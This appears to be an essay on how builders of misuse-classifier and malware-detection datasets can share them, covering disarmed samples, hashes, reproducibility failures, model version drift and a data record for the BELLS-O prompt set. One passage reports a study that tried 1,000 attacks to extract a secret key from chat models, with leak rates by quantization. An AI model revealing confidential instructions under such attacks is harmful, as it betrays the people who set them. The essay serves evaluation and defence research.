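If a builder publishes an evaluation set, other researchers can read the examples, dispute the labels and run their own classifiers on it. Developers can also train on it, which raises their scores without improving their classifiers, and some of the examples may help people do harm. A company that keeps its set private avoids both problems. But outsiders then have to trust the labels, and they can't tell whether the company dropped examples that its classifier got wrong.

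Malware researchers have had to find compromises, since a public folder of working malware is a hazard in itself.

### What malware researchers release

*EMBER2024* (2025) provides features, labels and other information for more than 3.2 million files, along with the code used to build the dataset, but not the files themselves. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) provides features for nearly 20 million Windows files, along with about 10 million malware samples disarmed so that they would not run. AndroZoo stores complete Android apps and lets approved researchers download them. DREBIN includes its malware but only the hashes of its harmless apps, which are useful only to someone who can find copies of those apps elsewhere.

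| Release | What others can repeat | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Features and labels | Training and testing on those features | Any feature that the builders did not extract |
| Disarmed malware | Extracting new features from the malware's code | Running the malware to see what it does |
| Access to a dated archive | Drawing a sample by the same rules | The original sample, unless someone published a list |
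| Hashes | The original test, if every file still exists | Every file that nobody kept |

Releasing only a set of features limits the questions later researchers can ask. *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024) notes that SOREL-20M has no results from string analysis, which examines the readable text in a file. A researcher could run that analysis on the disarmed malware, but would have to get harmless programs elsewhere. A detector could then learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning to tell malware from harmless programs.

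Disarming malware can also introduce a shortcut. Harang and Rudd set two fields in each malware file's header to zero. Windows normally reads one to determine what kind of processor the program needs, and the other to determine what kind of environment it runs in. If a researcher combines these samples with harmless programs, a detector can get every label right by checking for the zeros. Setting the same fields to zero in the harmless programs would prevent this.

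Text can be disarmed in a similar way. In the examples printed in their paper, Waibl and colleagues replaced a drug's dose with a note saying they had removed it. A builder could release a whole set of responses this way, but a response without the dose may no longer be harmful, and a classifier could learn to detect the note.

Hashes have worked badly for recovering harmless files. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learnt on Reproducibility in Machine Learning Based Android Malware Detection*, looked for DREBIN's 123,453 harmless apps among the roughly 10 million apps then in AndroZoo and found 57,307, or 46%. *RS-Del* (2023) used hashes to recover an earlier study's Windows malware from VirusShare, but no comparable archive of harmless programs existed, so the researchers took new ones from a virtual machine and assumed that they were harmless.

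In both cases, the harmless half was missing. Copyright is one likely reason, since companies own most harmless software and researchers can't freely distribute copies. Builders of misuse sets also have trouble releasing harmless examples, because ordinary conversations with an AI system are private.

Hashes are more useful when others can get the files from an archive such as AndroZoo. Chow and colleagues published the hashes of HyperCube, their dataset of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, so anyone with access to AndroZoo can look up the same apps. The sampling rules alone would not have been enough to reproduce the dataset. Old malware keeps entering the archive, and although a researcher can use AndroZoo's download dates to exclude later arrivals, two random draws from the same apps will still differ.

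Archives can also be slow to fill. When Tegegn and Rubin collected their data in 2025, AndroZoo held fewer than 100 distinct malware apps for each year from 2024 onwards, so they had to end their study with apps from 2023.

### One detector out of 24

Daoudi and colleagues examined how much published work on Android malware others could repeat. They searched ten years of papers from 16 leading conferences and journals, and found 24 that proposed a malware detector and matched their topic. They could attempt to reproduce only five of these, because the available data, code or description was insufficient for the other 19.

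In one study of Android malware detection, researchers distinguished reproduction, in which a different team uses the same experimental setup, from replication, in which the setup also changes. They reproduced one detector, MalScan, and replicated DREBIN, MaMaDroid and RevealDroid, but could do neither for DroidCat. They therefore succeeded with four of the five detectors they attempted, but fully reproduced only one of the 24 papers on their topic. Some of the original researchers helped them, so someone working only from public material might have done worse.

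Daoudi and colleagues successfully replicated DREBIN, but with changes to both the apps and the code. They replaced more than half of the harmless apps with others from the same period. The original code for extracting features was not public, so they adapted another team's version and updated it to a newer version of Python. If their score had differed from the published one, they could not easily have told whether the apps or the code caused the difference.

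### Why published scores are hard to compare

Many researchers avoid these problems by collecting their own apps, but this makes their scores hard to compare. Tegegn and Rubin tested six detectors on apps from different periods. On AndroZoo data, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, whereas papers that introduce detectors typically report about 95%. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one of the 18 tests. Reducing the share of malware in the test data from half to one-tenth lowered F1 by 19.7% on average.

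*Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* reports more favourable results. It tested new versions of 18 detectors from 2013 to 2023 on one set of 124,000 apps and found accuracies above 98%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because this set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless apps, and accuracy is a different measure from F1. Each study can compare its own detectors fairly because it tested them all on the same apps, but neither result can replace the other as an estimate of how well Android detectors work.

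Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers to see how researchers build their datasets, and identified 42 datasets. They checked each one against their five recommendations, which cover dates, repeated time splits, app stores, VirusTotal thresholds and size. Forty of the 42 violated at least three. The other two, Transcendent and the dataset from *TESSERACT*, followed only three.

Some breaches of the recommendations matter little, so the 95% is not the share of datasets that give wrong results. For example, a VirusTotal threshold of 4 counts as a breach, but it made no significant difference in the researchers' own test over the whole period. Most of the datasets are also older than the recommendations. The survey is better evidence that researchers leave important choices unexplained, such as the size of their datasets.

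### Sharing prompts and responses

How openly a builder can release a misuse set depends partly on whether its dangerous material is already public. Piet and colleagues released JailbreaksOverTime publicly, reasoning that the jailbreaks in it were already known. They would have preferred to test on AI companies' traffic, which they call the most accurate method, but considered this infeasible because of privacy restrictions.

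Waibl and colleagues restricted access to their set because it contains new harmful responses they had written. They review each request and grant access for a stated research purpose, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The testing software is public. Other researchers can therefore check the labels and rerun the tests, while the responses remain harder for the general public to get. An approved user could still train on the data or pass it on. The paper also contains the instructions used to generate the synthetic examples, so the restriction protects the texts more than the method of producing them.

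Large AI companies mostly keep their sets private, and they may have no choice when the sets contain real conversations. A company could still make its results easier to trust by publishing a hash of the whole set before testing begins. If it later shows the set to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed it since. Hashing each prompt separately would be less safe, because outsiders could guess short prompts and check their guesses against the hashes. The hash would not show that the set was any good, so the auditor would also have to read the examples.

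The company could also run the same classifier at the same threshold on a public set. Readers could then see whether the private set is easier or harder than one they know.

### The same name, a different model

A second test with identical prompts can give a different result because the classifier has changed. Companies sometimes update the model behind an interface without changing its name. The hate-speech study that Evertz and colleagues repeated named its model only as GPT-4, so readers can't tell which of several quite different versions produced its results.

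Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier. Of the 22 systems they could compare on prompts, 17 had recall within two points of the earlier figure. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| System and test | Change in recall, in points | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard, prompts | +9.0 | New code for reading its verdicts |
| Lakera Guard, responses | +7.8 | Probably an update by the company |
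| ShieldGemma, prompts | −6.5 | Temperature, which controls randomness, now set to 0 |
| GPT-5.2, prompts | −4.3 | Unknown |

The changes for ThinkGuard and ShieldGemma came from the testers' setup, but a reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that ThinkGuard had improved. Lakera Guard's gain is uncertain too, because the earlier test of responses included 100 hate-speech examples that the later one left out. But its false positive rate on prompts also rose, from 16.0% to 20.3%, which fits with an update to the product.

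Some tests become impossible to repeat because a model is withdrawn. xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast before Waibl and colleagues could include it in their repeated runs. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but copies can differ, often because developers have shrunk them by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential and tried 1,000 attacks to extract it. With 4-bit weights, one copy of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 15% of the attacks, while a copy from another distributor revealed it in 58%. Without quantization, the figures were 18% and 19%. These were chat models, but many guard models are also language models, and companies have the same reasons to shrink them.

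Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting enough detail for other people to identify the model and repeat the procedure. For a misuse classifier, that means recording:

- the exact version name, the date of the test, and whether the tester used an API or another interface
- for an open model, the repository, the specific revision, any further training and the level of quantization
- the full instructions to the model, its temperature and other settings
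- the code that turns an answer into a verdict, including how it counts refusals and blocked requests

The raw answers are also worth saving. If a later tester applies the new verdict-reading code to the old answers and the score changes, the code caused the change. Any remaining difference must come from the model, its settings or chance. Chance can matter even with fixed settings. In five identical runs by Waibl and colleagues at temperature 0, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 prompts, depending on the run.

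### A one-page record

Users of a dataset often have to discover its quirks for themselves. *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* reports that barely 10% of the DLLs (files of shared code that other programs load) in SOREL-20M are malicious, so a detector could learn to treat DLLs as harmless. A short record published with the data would have warned users about this.

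The table below is such a record for the BELLS-O prompt set, the 1,400 prompts that Waibl and colleagues used to test content moderation. The last column lists what their paper leaves out or what the set does not cover. The dataset's accompanying pages may fill some of these gaps.

| Field | Entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 11 kinds of harm, each with a short description; harm and intent must be clear | No version number |
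| Sources of harmful prompts | 300 handwritten, 420 from existing datasets, 380 synthetic | Number taken from each existing dataset |
| Sources of harmless prompts | 100 handwritten, 200 from one existing dataset | No synthetic prompts to match the harmful ones |
| Dates | Paper published in 2026 | When each prompt was written, collected and labelled |
| Labelling | Two authors approved every prompt and discussed disagreements | Independent annotators; a measure of agreement |
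| Duplicates removed | Exact copies among the synthetic prompts, then prompts with the same idea | A search across all sources and in public training data |
| Coverage grid | 100 prompts for each harm, mostly short and in English | Long prompts, conversations and borderline requests |
| Class ratio | 1,100 harmful to 300 harmless | An estimate of the base rate |
| Access | Reviewed requests, for research only | None |
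| Retirement date | None | A date, or a rule for setting one |

Listing the sources by class shows that the existing dataset used for 200 of the harmless prompts supplied no harmful ones. A classifier could therefore label 1,300 of the 1,400 prompts correctly, or 93%, just by recognising each prompt's source, compared with 79% for always guessing "harmful". This weakness matters little for the published results, because nobody trained the supervisors on this set, but it would matter a great deal if a developer trained a classifier on part of the set and tested it on the rest.

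Builders should also name any model that helped them choose examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered the synthetic prompts in BELLS-O and was then tested on them as a supervisor. It caught 77.4% of the synthetic harmful prompts but 57.8% of the other harmful prompts, the largest gap among 24 supervisors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that the filter favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models to catch. Paraphrasing the prompts afterwards would not have removed such a bias, because it was meant to change their style and keep their content.

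The retirement date is the easiest field to leave blank, and researchers can go on using an old set for years, as they have with DREBIN. A builder could retire a misuse set after a fixed period, or earlier if the policy changes or the prompts turn up in training data. Before switching, the builder should run the same unchanged classifier on both the old and new sets, so that nobody mistakes a harder test for a worse classifier. The builder could then publish most of a retired private set, leaving out users' conversations and dangerous answers. Outsiders could check the old labels, and training on the published prompts would no longer improve anyone's score on the current test.
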